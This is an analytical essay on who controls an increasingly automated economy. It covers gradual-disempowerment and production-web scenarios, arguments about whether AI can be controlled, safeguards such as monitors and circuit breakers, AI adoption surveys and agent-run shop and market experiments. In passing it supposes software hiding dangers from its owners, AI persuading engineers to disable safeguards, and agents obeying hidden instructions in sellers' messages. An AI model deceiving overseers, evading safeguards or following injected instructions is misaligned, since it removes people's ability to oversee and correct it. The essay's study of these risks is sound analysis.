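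In a 2021 essay, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a similar future, which he called the "production web". Companies first buy software that advises their managers and later let the software manage. Automated companies in mining, construction, energy and transport trade more and more with one another. Eventually people realise that these companies no longer serve them, but by then people need the companies to live and can't stop them. Resources that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and farmland, slowly run out.

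No single machine runs Critch's production web. If one company brought back its human managers, faster competitors would take over its business and the web would keep running. Critch's story is less convincing about the owners. If the software served their interests, it should warn them of the danger while they could still agree on a remedy. The story works only if the software hides the danger or fails to detect it, or if the owners understand it but cannot act together.

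Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, explains how even the owners might lose out. His thought experiment assumes a superintelligence (a machine far better than people at virtually everything), together with governments that hardly interfere in markets. It also assumes that firms that keep more of their earnings grow faster and crowd out the rest. In a simplified form of his equation, the earnings that firms keep are

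RE = F − wL − (i + δ)K − g

F is the value of what they produce. They pay wages w for labour L and a return i to owners and lenders on capital K. Their capital wears out at the rate δ, and they pay taxes g.

Competition would then reward firms for lowering each of these costs, including the payments to owners. Suppose two firms each earn 10 per cent a year on their capital. One pays half of this to its owners and grows by 5 per cent a year, while the other pays nothing and grows by 10 per cent. After 50 years, the first firm is about 11 times its original size and the second about 117 times. Pueyo concludes that owners would become parasites in the biological sense, because they would take resources from firms that could do without them. Firms could also do without senior managers once machines did their jobs. He finds some hope in this, since rich and powerful people would have as much reason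 as anyone to prevent it.

However, a firm that pays no dividends still has owners. Amazon paid none for decades, while its shareholders voted at meetings and could sell their shares at a profit. Owners would disappear only if firms owned themselves or one another, and lawmakers could forbid that. Pueyo assumes that governments barely interfere, which leaves out this most obvious remedy. He does suggest that it might come too late, because computers are creating dependence in every part of life and global competition makes it harder for governments to take power back from markets. The point of no return could therefore come well before superintelligence.

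Jedlička mainly objects that hardly anyone fights back in the gradual disempowerment scenario. Kulveit and colleagues describe many feedback loops, but according to Jedlička all of them make the problem worse. Historically, people have also organised against technologies, fought over them and changed how others used them. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who compared a new technology to an open door that people can decline to walk through. Jedlička also points out that people react to what they expect. A bank can fail because its customers think it will, and fear of AI could similarly cause a political upheaval before AI itself has changed much.

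Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist. They argue that those who resist would lose ground to those who don't, and that AI could make it harder for people to organise. The disagreement is therefore about how strong the resistance would be.

The AI laboratories' own calls to slow down support both sides. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace and that countries cooperate. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the pace needed managing. Later that month, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training its latest models until it had better safeguards.

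This is the kind of counter-reaction that Jedlička says is missing. But Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators, which it can accept on its own, and left the pace of development to be settled by an agreement with others. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down. A company that wants to slow down but waits for its rivals to do the same is in a position much like the one Kulveit and colleagues describe.

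Yampolskiy also answers "nobody", but his reason is technical and would hold even if every company and government cooperated. He points out that computer scientists normally check whether a problem has a solution before they spend years on it, yet he knows of no proof that people can control a highly capable AI. He argues that people can at best make AI safer but not completely safe, which is not enough if a failure could end humanity.

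His argument concerns self-improving superintelligence, and he accepts that people can fully control a simple program that plays noughts and crosses. Most of the software that firms depend on lies between the two, and his argument shows little about whether people can control it. He also quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that a claim of impossibility covers every design anyone could ever think of, so a single counterexample would refute it.

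### People

In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to stay in control without approving every decision. They agree that a person who has to approve everything a machine does will either start approving without checking or lose out to a less careful competitor. But they regard requiring such approval as an extreme form of control that few situations need.

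They list many other forms. An auditor can test a system before a company uses it, and a monitor can alert someone when it behaves oddly. A circuit breaker can stop it once it crosses a set limit. Engineers can give it access only to the data and tools it needs for its task, and they can make its actions reversible. The manager who can check only one price in ten could combine several of these. She could forbid any price below cost, halt the program if it changes more than 500 prices by over 20 per cent in an hour, and have it send her only the most uncertain cases. She would still not know why a lamp costs €14.90, but the program could no longer cause ruinous losses in an afternoon.

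Narayanan and Kapoor separate what an AI can do from the power people give it. They accept that AI will keep becoming more capable, perhaps without limit, but they would rather keep it from gaining much power. Many others who worry about superintelligence assume it will become powerful, so they try to give it good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI and telling it exactly what to do.

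Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to favour well-controlled AI, because badly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be good business. Their best example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which they describe as the most careful of four companies, is also the leader. Cruise took more risks and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They believe differences in safety helped cause these results.

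However, four companies are a small sample, and car crashes are easy to see. Customers would find it much harder to notice a program rejecting good loan applicants. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that companies in many industries have cut corners on safety when others suffered the consequences, but they think regulation can prevent this, as it did in meatpacking and on steamboats. Their analysis excludes military AI. They also concede that one company could become so large that its failure would cause many other failures. This is one reason they want less concentration, a position close to that of Grinin and colleagues, who call for breaking up AI monopolies.

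Their confidence rests partly on a prediction that AI would not be much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If AI could talk its supervisors into almost anything, human oversight would be worth little. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money. This casts doubt on the prediction but doesn't refute it, because people often give to charity willingly. A better test would be whether AI can talk an engineer into switching off a safeguard.

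*AI is not normal technology* objects to their reasoning because AI could change the economy gradually at first and still be unlike earlier technologies and harder to control. The objection is fair, because a slow start gives people time to build safeguards but doesn't show that the safeguards will work. The essay still finds that their policy conclusions may be correct, though for nearly the opposite reason. It argues that because AI is not normal, people must not slow the development of defences while attackers speed up.

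*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) is one of several replies Narayanan and Kapoor have made to critics. It describes the dispute as a clash of worldviews, each of which seems obviously true to those who hold it. They were puzzled that some readers adopted their view after OpenAI released a disappointing model, since one product is little evidence about the long run. The same caution should apply to an impressive product.

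Their later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight Institute), answers a critic who thinks AI has so far affected the economy like a normal technology but poses abnormal dangers. He wants governments to take extraordinary steps, such as restricting which models companies may release. The essay sets out the drawbacks of such steps and argues for making society more resilient to misuse and accidents instead. Its authors concede that governments have been reluctant to pay for this, and they call better policymaking hard but important "for the democratic process to work more generally" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2026). Their optimism therefore depends partly on governments becoming more willing to fund resilience.

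### What "control" means

Some of these disagreements would remain even if everyone had the same facts, because people use the word "control" for different things. Yampolskiy illustrates this with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under what he calls explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it waits until it can pull over safely. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order, because the exercise would do the passenger good.

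The passenger has more say in the first case and is safer in the second. In the last case he may be better off than if he had decided for himself, but the car is in charge. Someone could be content with the gym if they think control means getting good results, but not if they think it means having the last word.

The online shop could be partial evidence for all four answers at once. The supplier of its pricing program can withdraw it, the government can fine the supplier, and the manager can set a minimum price for every product. But if thousands of shops use programs that react to one another, nobody may have chosen the resulting price level. The table shows what each answer counts as control and which facts would help decide whether it is right.

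| Who controls | What counts as control | Facts in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | Whether a system runs, and on what terms | Can customers leave? Do owners notice when a system exceeds its instructions? |
| Governments | The limits that owners must respect | Do regulators find out in time, and are they willing to act? |
| Nobody | The direction of the economy as a whole | Can people who object act together before they lose their influence? |
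| People | The aims and limits of each system | Do safeguards work, and can firms that pay for them survive? |

A dispute about whether people control an automatic safeguard can seem to be about facts when it is about the meaning of "control". Narayanan and Kapoor count a circuit breaker as human control because people designed it and chose its limit. Someone more worried about gradual disempowerment could accept that people did both and still say they had lost control, if competition kept every firm from choosing a different limit.

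The pauses of 2026 may help show whether firms have as little choice as Critch and Pueyo suppose. If companies that slow down keep their customers and investors, owners have more freedom than that. If those customers and investors leave for less careful rivals, only governments or an industry-wide agreement could slow the race.

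## How far the economy as a whole is run by machines

Who controls these systems matters more if machines already make a large share of the economy's decisions. In 2011, the economist W. Brian Arthur argued that digital technology had created a second economy that ran largely by itself beside the physical one, and described it as "vast, silent, connected and unseen", a description he quotes in *The Autonomous Economy*.

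Arthur (2017), in *Where is technology taking the economy?*, took the idea further and concluded that intelligence was moving out of workers' heads and into algorithms that exchange messages with one another. By "intelligence" he meant only the ability to sense a situation and respond appropriately, which even a jellyfish has. He had checked in for a flight at Oslo Airport without meeting anyone. One machine printed his boarding pass, another printed his luggage tag and a screen showed him where to put the suitcase. His best business example is a Chinese phone app for borrowing money while shopping. One program recognises the customer's voice, others look up her bank accounts, credit history and social media profile, and others work out a loan offer, all within seconds.

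Complexity plays little part in Arthur's account. Cheap sensors produced masses of data, the data made new algorithms possible, and firms combined the algorithms into new kinds of business. Arthur therefore supports the claim that machine decisions are spreading through the economy, but not the claim that complexity is forcing people to accept them. His examples also differ in an important way, because the loan app decides who can borrow, while the airport machine prints a document according to fixed rules.

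### What one would have to measure

Wide use of AI, automation of tasks and decision-making by machines are three different developments, though people often treat them as one. If an employee of the online shop asks a chatbot to improve an advertisement, the shop uses AI. If software answers routine customer emails, the shop has automated a task. If software sets prices that nobody looks at individually, the software makes decisions. An economy could use AI widely and automate many tasks without being run by machines.

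Measuring how far machines run the economy would require knowing what share of decisions they make, how much depends on those decisions, and whether a person could still reverse them. Machines can make most of the decisions while little depends on them. The shop's program sets 20,000 prices an hour, or 480,000 a day. Suppose the manager makes only one decision that day, to rent a warehouse. The program has made more than 99.999 per cent of the day's decisions. But if each price affects profit by a fifth of a cent on average and the warehouse affects it by €50,000, the manager's decision accounts for 98 per cent of the money at stake. If she makes no other large decision for a year, the small effects of the prices add up, and the program's share of the money rises to about 88 per cent.

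No official statistics measure how far machines run a whole economy. The figure that comes close is the 2 per cent of AI applications in British finance that are fully autonomous, but it counts a program that approves a million loans the same as one that approves ten.

### How many firms use AI

There are far better figures on how many businesses use AI. The US Census Bureau surveys American businesses every two weeks, and the results represent all businesses with employees except farms, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026). Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists the share of businesses that had used AI in the previous two weeks, which rose from 17.3 per cent in mid-November 2025 to 21.8 per cent in late July 2026 and 24.6 per cent in early October.

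Earlier figures from the same survey are not comparable because the question changed. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about "any of its business functions". *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) shows how much the wording matters. Among companies with at least 250 employees, about 12 per cent said yes to the old question in September 2025, and about 30 per cent said yes to the new one by February 2026. Their average had reached 40.7 per cent by October. Because of a presidential order, the Bureau then changed the question again to ask about "Super Intelligence". The first two results under that name were 24.2 and 25.0 per cent, so the new term seems to have made little difference.

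A business counts as an AI user whether it lets AI set all its prices or has used it once to write a letter. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) notes that use varies by size and sector. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which draws on a more detailed set of questions from the same winter, reports that 57 per cent of the firms using AI had brought it into three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Workers mainly used it to write, analyse documents and search for information. Two-thirds of the firms that used AI used it only to help people with tasks, not to take tasks over.

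Measured AI use also depends on whether a survey asks firms or individuals. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares the Bureau's estimate that 18 per cent of firms used AI at the end of 2025 with a survey of individuals, about 41 per cent of whom used generative AI for work. Most American firms are very small, while a large share of employees work for big ones. When firms are weighted by number of employees, the Bureau's figure rises to 32 per cent.

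Surveys of managers give even higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people by the consulting firm McKinsey. Goldman Sachs surveyed small businesses that had taken part in its training programme, and The Tribune reported the results in *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

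| Survey | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kent Applied, from Census data, early October 2026 | US businesses with employees | Any business function, past two weeks | 24.6% |
| Allen, November 2025 | Individuals in the US | Generative AI for work | About 41% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, early 2026 | Executives in four countries | The firm actively uses AI | 69% |
| The Tribune, August 2026 | Former participants in a Goldman Sachs programme | The business uses AI | 86% |
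| Tinkoff and colleagues, May to June 2026 | Participants in a McKinsey survey | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

AI use can be widespread but shallow. More than two-thirds of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI regularly, but their use averaged 1.5 hours a week, which left most of the week for making decisions without it. Only 15 per cent of the businesses in the Goldman Sachs survey had fully integrated AI into their main operations.

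The McKinsey survey comes closer to measuring decision-making by machines because it covers AI agents. Among organisations with revenue above $1 billion, the share expanding their use of agents beyond trials rose from 27 to 40 per cent in a year, while among smaller ones it stayed at 22 per cent. But these figures include organisations that use agents widely in only one function. No more than 12 per cent of respondents reported such use in any single function, and the most common functions were IT, knowledge management and software engineering. Few respondents therefore worked for organisations that used agents widely in corporate finance, hiring or inventory management. An agent may also do all the preparation for a decision that a person then makes.

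The share of respondents who credit AI with any effect on their organisation's operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. This is weak evidence that profit gains from AI have not grown, because a company whose gain rose from 1 to 4 per cent of profit would be counted both times. However, the share that attributed at least 5 per cent of profit to AI and called its effect significant also stayed flat, at about 6 per cent. About a fifth of respondents said that running costs limited their use of AI. Competition gives firms no reason to replace human judgement where it is cheaper than AI.

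### How much work AI can finish alone

Surveys record what firms have tried, which may lag behind what the technology can do. The Remote Labor Index tests the technology on jobs that clients had paid freelancers to do. It covers 240 projects in 23 fields, including design, architecture, data analysis and video animation, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Scale AI, which developed the test with the Center for AI Safety, reports that the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200. An AI agent gets the client's instructions and must deliver the finished product. Human judges then compare the product with the professional's, as the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good.

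The best AI agent completed 2.5 per cent of freelance test projects in October 2025 and 16.1 per cent in July 2026, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*. That is a rise from 6 to about 39 of the 240 projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* attributes the record to Anthropic's Fable 5, which scored about double the 8.3 per cent of the company's earlier Opus 4.8.

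AI can save a firm time even if it succeeds at only 16 per cent of projects. Suppose a firm lets AI try 100 projects of 11.5 hours each, and a designer needs an hour to judge each result, or 100 hours in all. At a success rate of 2.5 per cent, the AI saves about 29 hours of work, so the firm loses time. At 16.1 per cent, it saves about 185 hours, and the firm comes out 85 hours ahead. If the AI costs little, trying it first becomes worthwhile at a rate of about 9 per cent, which the best agents passed in 2026. A person still has to check the work, because nobody knows in advance which projects will succeed.

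Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on such tests to go along with real usefulness. But they point out that the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, so even a very high score would not mean that AI could do a whole profession. The tests are also a limited measure of how far machines run the economy, because a client had decided what to commission, how much to pay and what to do with the result before each project began. An agent that scored 100 per cent would have automated the freelancer's task but none of the client's decisions.

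### Jobs

Arthur believed in 2017 that technological unemployment was becoming a reality. He compared work moving into software to factories moving abroad, after which many American workers never found equally good jobs. As an example, he wrote that algorithms were replacing radiologists, but American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025.

The strongest evidence for his view is that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI has fallen 19 per cent behind their employment in other jobs since late 2022, according to the Stanford figures. However, the researchers see no widespread displacement of workers so far.

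Other evidence suggests a small overall effect. Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. For the next three, they predicted a fall in employment of only 0.7 per cent, while employees expected a rise of 0.5 per cent. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that only 2 per cent of firms have cut jobs because of AI. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys on chatbot use to official records of pay and working hours for 11 exposed occupations. They found no significant effect on either up to 2024, and their results ruled out an average effect larger than one or two per cent.

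Young people can fall behind in employment even with very few layoffs if firms mainly stop hiring. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports that surveyed small businesses were about four times as likely to have skipped a hire because of AI as to have laid someone off. This would affect people looking for their first job much more than existing staff.

Remote work is another possible explanation for the gap. Many jobs that AI can help with can also be done from home, and home working spread only a few years before ChatGPT. Newcomers who rarely sit near experienced colleagues may learn more slowly, which would make them less attractive to hire. The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust*, an October 2026 article by an Oxford academic, argues that remote work limits informal learning. But the first version of the Stanford study, in 2025, found a similar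 pattern in jobs that people can't do from home, so remote work is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though it may have added to it.

So far, more managers have expected job losses than have seen them. In the McKinsey survey, 39 per cent expect AI to reduce their organisation's workforce in the coming year, up from 32 per cent a year earlier. The share who now report that cuts happened is only about half the share who expected them last year.

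How a firm adopts AI may matter more than how many people use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that firms that used AI in more business functions, and firms that had invested more in it, were more likely to report job cuts. Use by individual workers had no significant link with cuts after controlling for those two factors. This is a correlation, but it fits the difference between helping a person with a task and redesigning a process so that the task no longer needs a person. Even a firm that has redesigned its processes and stopped hiring junior analysts may still leave every decision to senior ones.

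### Shops and markets run by AI

A few experiments have tested machines' decision-making. In spring 2025, in an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claude chose the products, set the prices, dealt with customers through the office's messaging system and asked people from Andon Labs to restock it.

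Claude found suppliers for unusual requests, but it ran the business badly. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked and failed to accept an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost about $15. The shop's assets fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models ran shops in several cities and mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to better tools and fixed procedures, such as requiring Claude to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. A second AI acting as chief executive helped much less.

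The experiment is one of the few in which a machine made most of the kinds of decisions that define a machine-run economy, including what to sell and at what price. The conditions were also very forgiving, since the owners could afford the losses, most customers were Anthropic's own staff, and anyone could have closed the shop without harm. The models of 2026 are stronger than those used in either phase, but the improvement between the phases came partly from ordinary rules, as improvement in cloud computing did after IBM's manifesto.

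In 2025, researchers at Microsoft and Arizona State University simulated a market, Magentic Marketplace, in which 100 customer agents searched among 300 business agents for meals or home repairs, negotiated and paid. The best models bought almost as well as possible with an ideal search tool, but did worse with a realistic one. All the models were far too ready to accept the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer. Some models paid sellers who put false claims or hidden instructions in their messages, while others resisted.

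The preference for the first offer could start a race for speed like the one in financial trading. A restaurant owner who answers each enquiry herself would lose to a worse restaurant with a faster agent. Customers would gain nothing from this, and a simple rule could prevent it, such as requiring every agent to wait a minute and compare all the offers. The simulation used invented customers and AI models from 2025, so real markets may develop differently.

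### Whether AI research feeds on itself

The largest reported transfer of work to machines is in AI research. In September 2026 Anthropic announced an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. The share rose from below 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. People still supervise the work that Claude leads, and the company acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. A modest improvement could produce a large jump in the share if many projects were just below the threshold for "leads" in February and just above it in August.

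AI that improves AI could in principle start a process that speeds itself up. Kapeliushnikov (2025), in *Искусственный интеллект и проблема сингулярности в экономике* (Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Singularity in the Economy), sets out a model by Charles Jones that shows when this would happen. In the long run, the stock of useful ideas grows at the rate

g = n / (β − α)

Here n is the growth rate of the number of human researchers, alpha (α) is the share of research tasks that machines do, and beta (β) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as people use up the easy ones. If α reaches β, the denominator becomes zero and growth explodes. The table assumes that n is 1 per cent a year and β is 0.66.

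| Research tasks done by machines (α) | Growth of ideas per year |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5% |
| 26% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 6.3% |
| 60% | 16.7% |
| 66% | Explosive |

On these assumptions, the process would take off while people still did a third of research tasks. Most of the acceleration comes just before that point, so modest growth at 50 per cent automation would be little reassurance.

But Anthropic's 26 per cent is not a measurement of α. It covers one company in the field where AI is strongest, and leading a project differs from doing all its tasks. The value of β is also uncertain. Kapeliushnikov cites an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that the flow of new ideas halves each time the stock of ideas doubles. That would make β at least 1, in which case no partial automation of research would be enough. The model also assumes that more machine work can make up for scarce human work.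 If some research tasks are weak links, the last few that people perform could hold back the rest.

### Doubts about a growth explosion

Kapeliushnikov himself doubts that AI will cause such an explosion in growth, from 2 or 3 per cent a year to 20 or 30. No economy has ever grown so fast, and by his account even China never exceeded 10 per cent while it was catching up with richer countries.

His main theoretical argument is Baumol's cost disease, named after the economist William Baumol. Suppose one sector makes up half of an economy and grows by 10 per cent a year, while the rest doesn't grow at all. The whole economy then grows by 5 per cent. But as the growing sector becomes more productive, its products become cheaper, and people spend a larger share of their income on the rest. Once the growing sector has shrunk to 10 per cent of the economy, total growth is only 1 per cent. Farmers,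 for example, produce far more food with far less work than they used to, but in rich countries farming is now a tiny part of national output.

The disease depends on how readily people replace one kind of product with another. If they respond to cheap digital goods by buying so many that total spending on them rises, the fast-growing sector expands and growth accelerates. The economist William Nordhaus called this "Baumol's euphoria". He proposed six signs that should be visible in American data if explosive growth were approaching:

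- Firms can easily replace labour with capital (an elasticity of substitution above 1).
- Productivity growth accelerates.
- A rising share of national income goes to the owners of capital.
- The amount of capital used in production grows faster.
- Information technology makes up a rising share of the economy.
- Official statistics increasingly understate productivity because they miss digital services.

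Four of the six tests were clearly negative, and the other two were ambiguous or weakly positive. Even the positive ones implied that explosive growth would not arrive before the next century. Nordhaus published these results in 2021, before ChatGPT and the boom in data centres, so they are good evidence about the first decades of computing but not about the late 2020s.

Kapeliushnikov also argues that while researchers try to automate old tasks, they create new ones that people can at first do better than machines. If new tasks appear as quickly as machines take over old ones, people never run out of work. He expects resistance to automation as well. Airline pilots and aircraft owners, for example, would oppose a technology that made their skills and planes worthless, and they could press governments to block it.

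Slow growth would not prove that people still run the economy, because national output measures what people pay for and can fall in areas where machines have taken over completely. If machines made every decision in farming and food became cheaper, farming would make up an even smaller share of national output. Arthur imagined an economy in which machines provide everything for free. Everyone would have what they need, but measured output would be zero because there would be no prices or wages.

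### Are the sectors open to AI too small?

The article in The Korea Times makes a simpler case against an AI boom. It predicts that AI will raise output mainly in manufacturing and in professions such as law and banking, which together make up about 20 per cent of the American and British economies. If AI doubled productivity there and changed nothing elsewhere, total output would rise by 20 per cent. Childcare, elderly care, construction, hospitality and personal services would hardly benefit.

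The arithmetic is correct, but if anything it overstates the gain, because it assumes that more legal advice is as good as more childcare. With the weak-links equation and Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3 for the elasticity between tasks, the same doubling would raise output by about 8 per cent if nobody changed jobs. The assumption that AI can transform only 20 per cent of the economy is harder to defend. Jones and Tonetti take cognitive work to be a third of the economy, because accountants, planners and administrators work in every sector. The article also cites an estimate by its author's research group that up to half of American and British jobs are vulnerable to automation, which is hard to reconcile with the 20 per cent figure.

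Recent results also suggest that the boundary is moving. The projects in the Remote Labor Index include architecture, animation and product design, which are outside law and banking. In transport, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that self-driving vehicles have reached mass deployment with promising early safety records. In early October, 27.6 per cent of American businesses in health care and social assistance, which includes child care, used AI, compared with 24.6 per cent of all businesses.

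The sceptics have a stronger case on physical work. Stanford HAI also finds that robots still struggle in places not set up for them, such as ordinary homes. Nursing and residential care facilities use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and similar practices, according to Kent Applied, so much of the AI use in health care may be paperwork. None of the 2026 results suggests that machines will soon wash patients or repair roofs at scale.

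Low estimates of AI's economic effect rest on similar reasoning. Parinov (2025), in *Systemic Digitalization of Economic Mechanisms*, reports that the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise productivity by less than 0.53 per cent over ten years. Acemoglu assumes that AI will affect about 5 per cent of the tasks involved in making goods and services, while others suggest about 20 per cent. Such estimates can become outdated quickly, since the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in nine months. But that index measures what AI can do, and the surveys of firms show how slowly use can follow.

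Parinov's own objection is that this approach leaves out the time people spend coordinating with one another: finding out who can do what, agreeing on a plan, checking that everyone keeps to it and changing it when something goes wrong. He argues that AI could help with this in almost every job. He cites a 1997 study in which coordination took up about 69 per cent of engineers' time on large aerospace projects. Aerospace is an extreme case, and Parinov describes what AI might do without measuring what it has done. But people make many decisions about production, prices, investment and hiring while coordinating, so his argument bears more on how far machines run the economy than on growth. If software decided which contracts a building firm bid for and how many bricklayers it hired, the output figures would still show little effect of AI on construction.
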